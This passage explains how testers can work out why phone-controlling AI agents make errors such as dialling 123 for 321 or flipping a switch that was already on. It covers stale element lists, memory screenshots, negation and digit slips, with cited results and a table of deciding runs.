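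In a flip test, the log may show that the agent noted the switch was on and then tapped it anyway. To confirm that a tendency to act caused the error, the tester removes the demonstration and clears the memory. The tester then checks, as in Wu and colleagues' test, whether the agent still taps when told the switch's true position. This tendency can't explain a call to 123 instead of 321, because both requests require the agent to act.

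### Misreading the state of the screen

Many agents receive both a screenshot and a text list of the screen's elements, which the operating system or browser supplies. The list can be out of date. If the agent turns on a switch and the program captures the list before it updates, the screenshot shows the switch on while the list still shows it off. An agent that relies on the list may then tap again and turn the switch back off.

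Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, measured whether models follow the screenshot or the text list when the two disagree. In 120 tests on web pages, they changed one text value in the list but not the screenshot. For example, a button showed "Reservations" on screen while the list had "Budget Truck". They asked each model what the screen showed, first with the screenshot alone and then with both the screenshot and the list.

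The paper's main measure, the perception-fusion gap, is the share of cases in which a model switched to the list's value when given both the screenshot and the list. It includes only cases the model read correctly from the screenshot alone.

| Model | Right from the screenshot alone | Perception-fusion gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 71% |
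| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 75% |

People who saw the same conflicts followed the list only 3% of the time. The models could usually read the screen, so sharper screenshots wouldn't solve the problem.

The researchers found the same behaviour in conflicts they hadn't created. On live websites with changing values, such as clocks and price tickers, four openly available models gave the outdated value from the list in 38–88% of 42 cases. On Android screens, they tested 114 elements that were in the list but not visible. Three of the models reported 75–99% of these as visible, while Qwen3-VL-30B reported 19%.

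How an agent specifies its actions also matters. In tests on a simulated Android phone, general-purpose models that selected an item from an altered list chose the wrongly labelled item 80–93% of the time. Two specialised models that gave screen coordinates chose that item 2–7% of the time, though they missed the right target 20–36% of the time.

Telling GPT-5.4 to trust the screenshot cut its perception-fusion gap from 51% to 5%, but similar advice barely helped open models that had to act by choosing from the list. A better remedy was to crop the screenshot around the chosen item, check that the item matched the goal, and search for another if it didn't. In web tests with swapped text, this lowered the error rate from 96–100% to 56–75%.

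These experiments don't test whether models can tell if a switch is on or off. In the closest tests, models had to identify the type of control on the screen, such as an icon or a switch, and most general-purpose models followed the screenshot 80–98% of the time. It's uncertain whether an outdated entry for a switch's position would mislead a model as often as outdated text does.

A tester should save the screenshot and the list at every step and compare both with the switch's true position. If the list is wrong and the screenshot is right, running the agent with the screenshot alone tests whether the list caused the error. If both are right and the agent succeeds once the prompt states the switch's position, the agent had probably misread the switch.

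Outdated lists could affect dialling too. If the screen shows a 3 but the list still has an empty field, the agent might tap 3 again and call 3321.

### Old screenshots in the prompt

Some memories store screenshots as well as text, and the screenshots may also confuse the agent. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on desktop tasks with and without full screenshots from past runs. An AI judge labelled the failures and could give one run several labels.

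| Type of failure | No memory | Full screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task or the next step | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Misread the visible screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Missed an action hidden in a menu or shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Chose the right target but missed it | 27.5% | 36.1% |

The old screenshots slightly reduced misreading but made the agent worse at finding hidden actions and hitting its targets. If phone agents behave similarly, screenshots from memory are more likely to make an agent miss a switch or fail to find the whitelist in a menu than misread the switch's position. The agent succeeded a third more often when the researchers stored only the part of the screen around each successful action instead of full screenshots.

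Under their labels, a missed tap counts as the last type only if the agent's reasoning names the right target. If the log shows that the agent planned to tap "auto brightness" but tapped the row below, the tester should check how accurately it taps before suspecting that the demonstration misled it.

### Negation and digits

Embedding models are known to handle negation poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match images with text. Adding "not" to a phrase changed its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, so the embedding contained information about the negation, but the matching step did not use it properly.

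Models like CLIP usually don't select a phone agent's taps, but they may select what it retrieves from memory. Choi and colleagues' improved memory uses CLIP to find relevant past steps, so a request that says "do not turn on auto brightness" could retrieve a step that turns it on.

None of this shows how often phone agents overlook "not" in a request. A tester can measure this by wording the same request in two ways, such as "make sure auto brightness is not on" and "turn off auto brightness". If an agent with no demonstration and an empty memory fails only on the first wording, it probably has trouble with negation. Confusing "turn on" with "turn off" is a separate error, because neither phrase contains a negation.

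There is little evidence on how often agents enter wrong digits. Lee and colleagues saw agents enter wrong digits in ten-digit phone numbers, but they didn't measure how often each digit went wrong. In *DeltaReplay*, an AI judge approved 19 of 20 steps in which the system had replaced an old value. A program made those substitutions, so we can infer little from them about how reliably a model enters digits itself.

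An error-rate estimate can still help distinguish a slip from copying. Suppose an agent enters 2% of digits wrongly, with each error independent and all nine wrong digits equally likely. It would turn 321 into 123 about five times in a million runs, because the first and last digits would both have to change to specific wrong digits. Using 472 and 619 instead would also rule out an accidental reversal, since neither number is the other reversed.

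Tap positions can also help identify the cause. If the agent was asked to call 321, poor aim could explain a call to 221, because 2 is next to 3 on a phone keypad. It is a less likely explanation for a 1 in place of the 3, because those keys aren't adjacent. The tester can also ask the agent to write down the number before it opens the keypad. If it writes 321 and then calls 123, it read the request correctly and went wrong later. Writing the number down may prevent the error, so this check belongs in a separate run.

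### Choosing the deciding run

Removing one possible cause at a time can mislead the tester when either of two causes could produce the same wrong action. If both the video and a stored run contain the number 123, the agent may still call 123 after the tester removes either one. It is safer to remove both, check that the agent calls 321, and then restore them one at a time. Each version needs several runs.

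In the table, the video shows someone dialling 123 or turning off auto brightness.

| Request | Observed error | Candidate causes | Deciding run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 321 | Calls 123 | Copied the video or a stored run | Remove the video and clear the memory, then restore one at a time |
| Dial 321 | Calls 323 or 121 | Copied one digit, or made a slip | Reverse the pair: show 321 and ask for 123. Copying should now bring in digits from 321 |
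| Dial 321 | Calls 221 | Poor aim | Remove the video, clear the memory and check the tap positions |
| Dial 321 | Calls 3321 | Outdated element list | Supply the true contents of the field after each tap |
| Turn on auto brightness (already on) | Turns it off | Copied the video or a stored run, misread the switch, or tends to act | Remove the video and clear the memory. If the error remains, supply the true state. If the agent still taps, it probably tends to act |
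| Turn on auto brightness (off) | Reports completion without tapping | Copied the end state, misread the switch, or confused "on" with "off" | Supply the true state. If the error remains, reverse the pair: show "turn on" and ask for "turn off" with the switch on |
| Turn on auto brightness (off) | Turns it on, then off again | Outdated element list or misread switch | Supply the true state after each tap |
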